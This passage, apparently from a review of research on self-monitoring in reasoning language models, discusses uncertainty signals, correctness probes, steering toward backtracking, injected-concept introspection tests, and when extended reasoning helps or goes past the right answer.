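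Both this study and Theron's tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Its uncertainty profile predicted wrong answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.783, while the lowest confidence it stated in a trace predicted them with an AUROC of 0.550. This is consistent with a model that has information about its errors but does not state it, though the comparison is uneven. Theron excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the model, which makes prediction harder. Grünefeld and colleagues used one trace per problem from the whole test, so their classifier could succeed partly by detecting difficult problems.

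A signal that tracks errors on the same problem might still have no influence on what the model writes. The software calculates token entropy from the output of the network's last layer. The next pass receives the chosen word and the stored internal states, but not the entropy. Some layer might compute a similar quantity from those states and use it, but a classifier outside the network can't show whether this happens. The study's third measure is even less accessible to the model, because it requires a separate backward calculation through the network that involves all its parameters. The model also has no access to the classifier, which was trained with the answer key to interpret these measures.

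Probes for correctness read a model's internal states directly. They may indicate whether an answer is correct without explaining the model's behaviour, just as a doctor can detect high blood pressure in a patient who feels nothing and behaves as usual.

High token entropy can also make a word such as "Wait" more likely even if the model isn't monitoring its own reasoning. Similarly, an animal may decline a hard trial only because it is weakly inclined towards the other responses.

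In one pair of traces from Grünefeld and colleagues, uncertainty rose at decisions and transitions whether or not they were mistakes, which illustrates how hard it is to identify errors from these curves. Qwen3-0.6B had to calculate how much more likely one result of a die roll was than another. In both traces, it correctly found probabilities of 50% and 25% and considered giving either their difference or their ratio. In the wrong trace, the model chose the ratio and answered 200%, and uncertainty peaked at that choice, at about 2.4 times the surrounding level. But that trace also had several earlier peaks, and the correct trace had a peak where the model chose the difference. The largest peaks in both traces came at the opening and at the heading before the final answer, where the text changes format.

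### From ordinary models to reasoning models

Reasoning training largely removes a model's tendency to leave its own errors uncorrected. Tsui found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output corrected planted errors in its own solutions slightly more often than errors in the user's message, except on the trivial questions. An 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on those. Qwen3-14B corrected 84.3% of the planted errors with long reasoning turned on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 86.8%. Both modes use the same parameters, so the difference comes from whether the model checks its work rather than from its knowledge.

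The ability to respond to written doubt therefore appears in both kinds of model. Theron's negative result on monitoring is less certain to carry over to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to use whatever internal sign of error it has, or it could teach the model to check everything. The frequent confirmations that Kang and colleagues found on easy problems suggest the second. Tsui's results don't distinguish between the two possibilities, because the errors were planted. None of these studies of reasoning models compares how often spontaneous doubt follows wrong steps with how often it follows correct ones in repeated attempts at the same problem.

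## Signals of correctness and doubt inside the model

A model's internal states may contain information about an error even when the model states 99% confidence in the wrong step. Researchers look for this information with probes, then test whether it affects the output by changing the states while the model is writing.

### Reading an internal state and changing it

At every position in the text, each layer of a transformer outputs a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. To build a probe, a researcher collects these vectors at many answers, labels each answer as right or wrong, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the vector. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

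p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along that direction.

Steering adds a direction to the state instead of measuring it:

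h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the state the opposite way. Researchers often compute v as a difference of means. They average the states in sentences where the model shows some behaviour, such as backtracking, and subtract the average over all sentences. If each state had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) in backtracking sentences and (1, 1) over all sentences, v would be (2, 0), and steering would change only the first number.

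A probe may read information that the model doesn't use. If wrong traces tend to be long, for example, a probe can predict errors from signs of length that don't influence what the model writes next. Strong steering may trigger a behaviour that normally has a different cause in the model.

### Probes that predict correct answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the answers that six reasoning models reached partway through their traces were correct. They split each trace at paragraphs containing phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", then used a Gemini model to extract each piece's answer and mark it right or wrong. The probe took as input the last layer's state at the final token of each piece. A linear probe was often good enough.

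These are the AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues write that every probe scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem it was trained on, but this model's probe trained on KnowLogic scored 0.67 there. The probes trained on mathematics transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly to logic. The AIME scores come from only 30 problems.

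Problem difficulty could account for much of this. In the invented set of 50 hard and 50 easy problems, a probe that detected only whether a problem was hard would reach an AUROC of 0.77. The MATH test set has about seven proposed answers per problem, so one could compare right and wrong answers to the same question, but the published scores pool all the problems.

The probes could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. These figures are hard to judge because about 77% of the answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have scored about 77%. Zhang and colleagues weighted the training to make up for this imbalance, and such weighting can lower overall accuracy. A probe trained on an ordinary Llama model of the same size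 did much worse than one trained on the reasoning model, so training on long reasoning may strengthen the signal.

The researchers then used the probe to stop the reasoning once its estimated probability that an answer was correct reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model wrote 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2% on MATH, compared with 88.6% when it stopped on its own. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no change in score. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, scoring about 82.5% at a token count where stopping with the probe scored 87.4%.

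Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. Their experiment shows that the model keeps writing after its internal state strongly suggests a right answer, but the signal might still have some influence. For instance, the model could reconsider answers with a low probe score more often or more thoroughly than answers with a high one. Its training also did little to encourage stopping early, since it was trained to imitate R1, whose own training did not penalize length below the maximum.

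### Signals that come before the error

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe separated wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but the models' stated confidence was almost as high in wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as in right ones (4.87).

The AUROC was already 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before the text contained any error to detect, so the early signal must be a forecast. A model could make such a forecast by recognizing a kind of problem it often gets wrong. That information would be useful, but it would not identify which line to check.

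The probe also outperformed text-only detectors by 0.20. This resembles Hampton's test for private information, with the text-only detectors as the outside observers. The internal states contained information that these detectors missed, although a better detector might have found it in the text.

The paper calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because four attempts to intervene on it failed. In one, the experimenters replaced states in wrong traces with states from correct traces, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. This failure is weak evidence about the error signal because the replaced states also carried the topic, the numbers and the place in the sentence. An intervention can also fail to improve answers even if the signal affects how often the model expresses doubt.

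*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) defends a more favourable view of internal confidence. It builds on evidence that a model stores an evaluation of its answer, which drives its stated confidence and can differ from the probability it gave that answer. According to the paper, this evaluation predicts which errors the model can correct, and none of the behavioural signals do. The paper argues that the process that selects 100,800 as the best answer can't also reject it, so a model needs a second evaluation to find its own error. This argument is a little too strong, because if 100,800 were only slightly more probable than 104,400, that would already be a reason for doubt. The paper hypothesises that reasoning models have learnt to use the second evaluation to trigger backtracking.

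*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) also looks for changes of mind, by tracking which answer a model favours as it reasons through internal states instead of words. It counts a reversal when one option leads for at least three steps, another then leads for at least three, and the second becomes the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and those cases had 34% higher accuracy. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals.

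These models changed their answers without writing any doubt, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that uncertainty has no effect unless it is written down, at least for models of this design. The paper describes the reversals as error correction, but a model could also reverse without detecting an error, because evidence for the better option takes longer to build up. The higher accuracy also doesn't prove that reversing helped, since the questions that produce reversals may differ from the others.

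### Steering a model to backtrack

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that underlie particular reasoning behaviours. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in reasoning traces for 500 tasks, with separate labels for backtracking (dropping one approach for another) and statements of uncertainty. For each label, the researchers computed a difference of mean activations, using the tokens at the start of each labelled sentence and the token just before it. They chose the layer where the direction had the largest estimated effect on the next word.

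On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made three models trained on R1's output backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Adding or subtracting the uncertainty direction similarly raised or lowered how much they expressed uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues report that most of the behaviours correspond to distinct directions.

The uncertainty direction comes from model-written sentences that express uncertainty, and the test was whether the model then produced more such sentences. A direction that encodes only the habit of writing "I'm not sure" would also pass this test. Showing that the direction encodes uncertainty about the model's own work would require finding that it is stronger in wrong attempts than in right attempts at the same problem.

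Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, came closer to separating the word from what precedes it. They found that a direction computed from the model's states 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence, worked better than one computed from the backtracking itself. They gave the same traces to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output and to its base model, and computed a direction from each.

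Either direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74 (1 means identical). Ward and colleagues also found that the base model's direction doesn't simply raise the probability of "wait" or "but" when projected onto the vocabulary. It therefore seems to represent something more abstract, which reasoning training has connected to backtracking.

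It is less clear that the direction linked to backtracking represents self-doubt. It is present throughout much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is there. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several triggers. The base model had not written the traces, yet its states while reading them yielded a direction that worked almost as well. At least part of what leads up to backtracking must therefore be detectable from the text by a closely related model.

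Adding random noise to the reasoning model's states also raised the share of "Wait", and the output stayed coherent. Self-monitoring would predict this if the noise disrupts the calculation and the model detects the disruption. But the model could also produce "Wait" because no other response is strongly favoured, as may have happened with the dolphin that declined hard trials. Measuring whether "Wait" follows noise mainly when the noise has caused an error would help to distinguish these explanations. Ward and colleagues leave the effect for later work.

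### Internal signs of an "aha moment"

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, relate doubt to difficulty without intervening in the model. They compared models trained on R1's output with ordinary counterparts on two kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could vary. The solver works out who is lying in knights-and-knaves puzzles and combines given numbers to reach a target in Countdown.

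At the start of each sentence, they compared the total probability of words such as "Wait" with that of words such as "Calculate":

score = log(P(reflective words) / P(calculating words))

The formula adds a tiny constant to each probability so that it also works when one is zero. A score of 0 means that the two groups are equally likely. The average score rose with difficulty in both kinds of model, and in the reasoning models it eventually passed 0. So the tendency to write words of doubt depends on how hard the puzzle is, as we would expect if it were only a response to difficulty.

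The same study measured the probabilities the models assigned to their own sentences. Reflective sentences had low probabilities, and one reasoning model gave "Hmm." a probability of only 0.05. Like high token entropy, a low probability is weak evidence that the model doubted its answer. The reasoning models' average uncertainty rose with difficulty on Countdown but fell on knights and knaves, perhaps because the models repeated the given statements more often.

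Yang and colleagues claim that the early layers of reasoning models distinguish levels of difficulty clearly and that later layers blur them. Their evidence is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap. In one reasoning model, the score fell from 0.007 in an early layer to −0.045 in a late one. The highest score they report for any model is about 0.01. By this measure, the difficulty levels hardly separated in any layer, so the claim has little support.

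### Reasoning as a debate

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), a different group from Kim, Luo and colleagues, offer an account of backtracking that doesn't depend on uncertainty. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they argue that a reasoning model simulates a conversation between different perspectives. In the bottle problem, one voice would give February 28 days and another would object that 2024 was a leap year. Their disagreement would lead to the correction, without the model having to register that it was unsure.

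One study used a separate language model to count conversational behaviours in reasoning traces for 8,262 problems. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely than those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. These behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

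Kim, Lai and colleagues also used a language model to identify the separate voices, and it found five in one chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker. To validate the model, they gave it transcripts of human debates without speaker labels. It assigned the text to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. The model can therefore tell real speakers apart, but this doesn't show that a single trace contains several voices, because a model asked to describe the perspectives in a text can also find different perspectives in one person's deliberations.

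Their steering experiment had the largest effect on accuracy in this line of work. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's states into many features. From 32,768 features in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, they chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realization, such as "Oh!". They added it at every token while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown problems. One problem was to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

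| Steering with the surprise feature | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Subtracted | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Added | 54.8% |

Adding the surprise feature also led to about 5.8 more checks against the target and 0.9 more cases of backtracking per trace. In a control test, randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 points more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones, and the surprise feature improved it far more than either.

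This result is better evidence for cueing than for self-monitoring. Adding the feature at the same strength at every token doubled accuracy, even though it gave the model no information about where it had gone wrong. Subtracting the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, about 34 problems, so the surprise that the model expressed on its own seems to have contributed little, unless other features could compensate for the loss.

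Countdown suits such an intervention well. A solver has to try many combinations and can check each result against the target, so a model that keeps generating "Oh! Another idea" has more chances to succeed and loses little when an objection is groundless. Many of the additional checks were presumably additional attempts. Kim, Lai and colleagues adjust for length when they count conversational behaviours, but not when they report the accuracies in the table. On a long calculation with no target to compare against, the same intervention could make a model abandon correct work.

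In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on Countdown, with rewards for correct answers and proper format, raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Conversational behaviours also became more common, although they were not directly rewarded. Before reinforcement learning, a second version was trained on written dialogues and a third on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version scored about 38% and the monologue version 28%. With a Llama model of the same size, the dialogue version scored 40% after 150 steps and the monologue version 18%. The Qwen model without the earlier training eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

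Kim, Lai and colleagues conclude that conversational structure itself is responsible, but dialogues also contain more questions, rejected ideas and alternative methods than monologues do. The comparison by Kim, Luo and colleagues has the same problem, because the solutions that expressed no doubt also lacked exploration. The debate account adds something distinct only if varied perspectives help even when the number of attempts is the same. Steered traces activated a wider range of features for personality and expertise, even after adjusting for length, though this variety could be a by-product of trying more approaches.

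### Direct tests of access to internal states

Some researchers measure or change a model's internal states, then ask the model about them. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. They chose a direction in the model's states and showed the model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's own state for that sentence had fallen along the direction. The model then had to label a new sentence.

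Llama and Qwen models improved as they saw more examples. They did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse on directions that had no clear meaning and explained little of the variation in the models' internal states. Their performance remained well below what an ideal observer of those states could achieve.

An outside reader might do as well as the models did, since anyone who sees that immoral sentences are labelled 0 can label the next one without access to a model's internal states. Ji-An and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They also asked models to push their internal states towards one label while processing a sentence chosen for them. The models could do this slightly without writing any text, and much better when they wrote the sentence themselves.

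Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, used a stricter test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the state that a word such as "dust" produces in a Claude model, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's states during an unrelated conversation. The model had been told this might happen and had to say whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, it had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't infer the answer from its own text.

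Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards "yes". When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected word.

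This is better evidence of private access than any error probe provides, because the experimenter planted the state and no other reader could have seen it in the text. But the access is unreliable, and detecting an injected word is very different from detecting a miscounted month. Lindsey also notes that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialized.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to checking one's work. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal states before that point, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intentional. It apparently compared the text with its earlier internal states.

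This kind of comparison could catch slips, such as randomly sampling 3,900 when the network gave 3,600 a higher probability, but not the leap-year error, where the model writes exactly the number it computed. Detecting that error requires a signal that the computation itself was faulty.

Evidence on ordinary problem solving is less encouraging. Ji-An and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using an internal mechanism that estimates the sum as near 92, but described different steps when asked how it got the answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning. Any reader can measure that length from the text, so the model struggled even with monitoring that requires no access to its internal states.

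### Changing the correctness signal alone

Probe studies find signals that predict errors, and steering studies find directions that produce doubt. Connecting these findings would take an experiment that changes only the correctness signal and measures whether written doubt and correction follow.

Suppose a model has just written 3,600 × 28 = 100,800. The experimenter would first find a direction in the model's internal state that separates right from wrong steps, using repeated attempts at the same problems so that the direction can't just encode difficulty. They would then leave the text unchanged, push the state towards "wrong" and let the model continue many times. They would do the same after 3,600 × 29 = 104,400, then repeat both tests with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. As in Ward and colleagues' test, they would also need to check that the direction doesn't by itself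 raise the probability of "Wait".

| Result of pushing the signal towards "wrong" after a wrong step | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| More doubt about that step and more corrections | The model uses the signal to monitor its work |
| More "Wait", with no more corrections | The signal triggers a phrase that does little |
| More corrections without words of doubt | Monitoring that the model need not write down |
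| No change | The model does not use the signal |

Pushing the state the other way, towards "right" after a wrong step, would be just as informative. If the model normally corrects some of its wrong steps because of this signal, the push should prevent those corrections. It would remove a signal the model produced itself instead of adding an artificial one, as the first push does.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) identifies much the same gap in earlier studies, which have steered uncertainty, backtracking and reflection without establishing whether correctness has a direction that can guide a model to the right solution. The paper uses a task called ChainSearch to test whether reasoning models can detect when they are on the right track, in both successful and failed searches.

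*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which pushes a model's state along a confidence direction after the model has proposed an answer. One analysis covers wrong answers to problems on which the model found the right answer at some point, either in the same trace or in another attempt. Raising confidence made the model less likely to recover the right answer, and lowering it made recovery slightly more likely. When the proposed answer was already right, raising confidence left the model about as likely, or slightly more likely, to keep it.

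Both effects on wrong answers go in the direction that the self-monitoring explanation predicts, and the experiment produced them without changing the text. But a confidence direction is not necessarily a correctness signal. Pushing along it could also make the model more inclined to finish, regardless of any internal signal about whether its work was correct. The effects were also small. Only 11% to 16% of traces proposed more than one distinct answer, and raising confidence hardly changed overall accuracy. For these models, reconsidering complete answers can explain only a small part of the benefit of reasoning tokens. The experiment does not show how much they gain from doubts about earlier steps, such as the number of days in February.

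## Which tasks gain from reasoning, and what its length tracks

The explanations also differ on which tasks should benefit from reasoning. If reasoning tokens mainly store intermediate results, they should help most on tasks with many such results. If they mainly help a model resolve its own uncertainty, they should help on any subject where the model is often unsure and has some way of checking. A model that monitors itself should also write more on problems that it tends to get wrong, even if most other models find them easy.

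### Mathematics, symbols and everything else

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison across tasks, though it predates the spread of reasoning models. It covers 110 papers, found in a search of 4,642 conference papers, that together report 1,218 comparisons between a chain of thought and a direct answer. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

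They also separated planning from execution. In mathematics, the model first wrote a short Python program as its plan, which for the bottle problem would multiply 12, 60, 5 and the number of days. It then either gave the answer at once or worked through the program step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. If reasoning text helped mainly by leading the model to the right method, the plan alone should have produced most of the benefit. For many models and datasets it did not, and the models also needed to write out the execution. The interpreter usually did better still, even though it does no self-monitoring, so unreliable execution evidently limited these models more than a lack of self-criticism did.

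These results favour decomposition. If the gains came only from extra computation, reasoning should have helped a little on every task, unless the other tasks could not benefit from it. If they came from cueing, reasoning should have helped on MuSiQue, where each question links several facts, but Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement there. They did find an improvement for 10 models on StrategyQA, a benchmark designed to reward splitting a question into steps. The results are little evidence for or against self-monitoring, because models prompted in this way seldom expressed doubt.

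### Turning reasoning on and off

Many recent models can answer with long reasoning turned on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same parameters. A model can still write out steps with long reasoning off, so the comparison measures what long reasoning adds to short reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 1,664 tokens on MATH-500 problems with reasoning off, and 8,003 tokens of reasoning with it on.

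This may explain some surprisingly small gains on symbolic tasks. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of algorithmic problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 60.8% and the standard version 58.6%. When the researchers varied the reasoning budget from zero to the maximum, weak models gained 24 to 44 points on the hard problems, while OpenAI's o3 gained less than 4.

Otherwise the pattern from 2024 largely holds. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which additional reasoning generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but did little or nothing in 72 other domains. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models judging other models' answers got 16.6% of the examples in the reasoning category right only with reasoning on, and 1.7% only with it off. In routine chat, both modes were right 93.4% of the time. Reasoning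 also brought large gains on difficult chat, so the benefit isn't confined to calculation.

Reasoning can also make answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks that people do worse when they think in words, and on one of them o1-preview scored 36.3% below GPT-4o. Those are two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on one test of understanding other people's beliefs and lost every comparison on another. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which covers tasks on individual characters, reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognizing palindromes and barely changed Gemma4-31B's, which was already close to perfect.

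The benefit of reasoning also depends on difficulty within a single kind of task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave pairs of models, one standard and one reasoning, puzzles of increasing complexity. The standard models did as well or better on simple puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones, and both failed completely on the most complex. The decomposition hypothesis predicts the first two findings, since simple puzzles have few intermediate results to store. Errors accumulating over many steps could explain the third.

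The form of the reasoning also depends on the task. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, labelled the actions in 3,376 traces by two DeepSeek models. When the models had to predict a program's output, they mostly tracked the values of variables. When they debugged, they repeatedly examined evidence, proposed a fix and checked again. Traces that other models had judged invalid contained more repeated reflection and unproductive redesign. This finding is partly circular, because the judges could mark a trace invalid for unnecessary detours even if its answer was right.

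### Collecting evidence and weighing it

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which players first collect evidence and then draw a conclusion from it. Each of four buttons lights up red or green when pressed. One button is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others light up red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds. The player then names the biased button, and only this final choice counts.

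Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the chance that A is the biased one rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. A second red raises it to 52%. The best possible player wins 67.8% of games, and the 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%.

The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts:

sampling loss = best possible success rate − success rate of a perfect reasoner who sees the player's evidence

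inference loss = success rate of that perfect reasoner − the player's own success rate

Suppose a model wins 50% of its games, and a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would win 62%. The inference loss is then the 12-point difference, and the sampling loss is 5.8 points. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by only 3.0. Yet gpt-oss 20b, the model for which Guiomar and colleagues give token counts, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for sampling rounds and about 2,000 to 5,000 for final decisions.

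If only the amount of processing mattered, the phase with more tokens should have improved more. One weakness of this argument is that inference loss varied much more between models than sampling loss did, so there may have been more of it to remove. But every model had a higher sampling loss than the human players, so sampling also had room to improve.

The best way to sample in this game is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, and the same rule gives the best final choice. So once a model has added up the evidence, it can sample well without further calculation, as long as it sees that the rule applies. The estimated success rate was also higher in 15-round games than in 2-round games, by 40 points with extended reasoning, about 11 for models limited to 500 tokens of reasoning, and about 3 for models that had to answer in a single token. Decomposition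 predicts this pattern, because a longer game has more observations to keep track of.

One might expect a system that acts well on its own uncertainty to gain most in choosing what to look at next. The lack of such a result is only weak evidence against self-monitoring, because the player is uncertain about a button rather than about its own reasoning.

### What happens to the spread of answers

Some questions have no single right answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences. In one part, called MNLI, they decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 people choose "implies", 35 "neither" and 5 "contradicts", a good model should give those answers probabilities of about 60%, 35% and 5%.

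Seven reasoning models gave probabilities for the possible answers before and after reasoning. In nearly every case, the probabilities after reasoning were slightly closer to the distribution of human judgements, even when accuracy fell. On MNLI, for example, a Qwen3 model's accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its distance from the human judgements shrank from 0.093 to 0.080, where zero is a perfect match.

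The researchers then gave each model the reasoning text of every other model. On MNLI, the model that wrote the text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in distance from the human judgements, while the model that read the text explained 83%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning text determines the top answer, and that the reading model's existing tendencies determine the rest of the distribution over answers.

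Both halves of this conclusion need qualifying. The text's control over accuracy came mostly from its end. Removing the last tenth of each text cut its share from over 99% to 65%, and removing the last fifth cut it to 38%. The texts often close with an explicit conclusion, which a model can copy. The 9% shows only that the spread depended little on which model had written the text. Reasoning did affect the spread, since almost any text brought it closer to the human one.

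On questions with one right answer, reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models of two sizes, with reasoning on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The match rate rose on all five tests for both model sizes. Because accuracy differs between the modes, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The match rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

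Decomposition may explain this. Arithmetic slips produce varied wrong answers, and writing out the steps prevents many of those slips. It leaves a mistaken premise in place, and correct arithmetic then gives the same wrong result every time, as starting from 28 days always gives 100,800. The remaining errors would be the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off and of an error when it was on.

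### Predicting the gain from the first 50 tokens

In *Token Signature*, Liu, Xu and Li (2025) tried to predict from a model's own probabilities whether a chain of thought would help. They gave each question to four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, with no instruction to reason or to answer directly, and recorded the probability of each of the first 50 output tokens. For each benchmark, they averaged the probabilities at each position and predicted a gain if the averages tended to rise.

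The prediction was right for 89.2% of combinations of model and benchmark. When the trend was calculated for each question first and then averaged, the prediction was right for 69.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the more accurate version was right on 13 of 14 benchmarks. But a simple rule that predicts a gain only in mathematics and symbolic logic would have been right on 12, so most of this success needs no information from inside the model.

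One benchmark suggests that whether a chain of thought helps depends on the model as well as the task. On its deductive logic problems, a chain of thought helped two Llama models but hurt Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

The gains came where the model's confidence in its next word grew. If a model used reasoning mainly to resolve doubt, the largest gains might instead come where it was least sure. Liu and colleagues suggest that a downward trend in confidence reflects uncertainty that makes a chain of thought unsuitable. A simpler reading is that calculations become more predictable as they proceed, since the text before "=" largely fixes what follows. Without instructions on how to answer, a model will often start a word problem by writing steps, but start a common-sense question with its answer and then give an open-ended explanation. The trend may therefore reflect whether the question calls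 for worked steps or an open-ended explanation.

### Writing past the right answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured how much models write after they first reach the right answer:

ratio = number of the step where the correct answer first appears / total number of steps

If the bottle trace reached 104,400 in line 6 and the model then checked it for six more lines, the ratio would be 0.5. For three reasoning models on MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses continued past the first correct answer. In one response, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. Qwen3-8B did little better on this measure than a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model.

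Only someone with the answer key can tell that those 452 tokens were unnecessary, and the ratio leaves out responses in which a check corrected a wrong answer. The evidence conflicts on whether models check more when they are more likely to be wrong, which is the question that matters for self-monitoring. Kang and colleagues found more reflections on easier problems, but *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) finds that the number of times a correct answer appears in a trace rises with the difficulty of MATH-500 problems. Some of the checking looks routine, since *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that evaluation increases towards the end of traces in mathematics, logic and language tasks.

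Huang and colleagues argue that a model's token probabilities indicate when to stop reasoning, but that the usual way of choosing tokens hides this. Their method extends several partial traces at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 84% with random sampling, writing 3,419 tokens on average. Extending four traces in parallel raised the score to 92% and reduced the average to 2,609 tokens. In wider searches, the marker that ends the reasoning was the top-ranked candidate whenever it appeared.

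The model may therefore have information about when it is finished. The experiments that stopped the reasoning with a probe also suggest this. But traces without hesitation tend to have a higher average probability, because words such as "Hmm" tend to be improbable, and the end marker is likely after a trace that reads like a finished solution. The search may also have improved accuracy by avoiding chance slips, because the random sampling used a temperature of 1, which lets improbable tokens through.

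The redundancy seems real. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, training on the shorter traces cut the same model's responses on MATH-500 from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens, while accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93%.

### What the length of the reasoning follows

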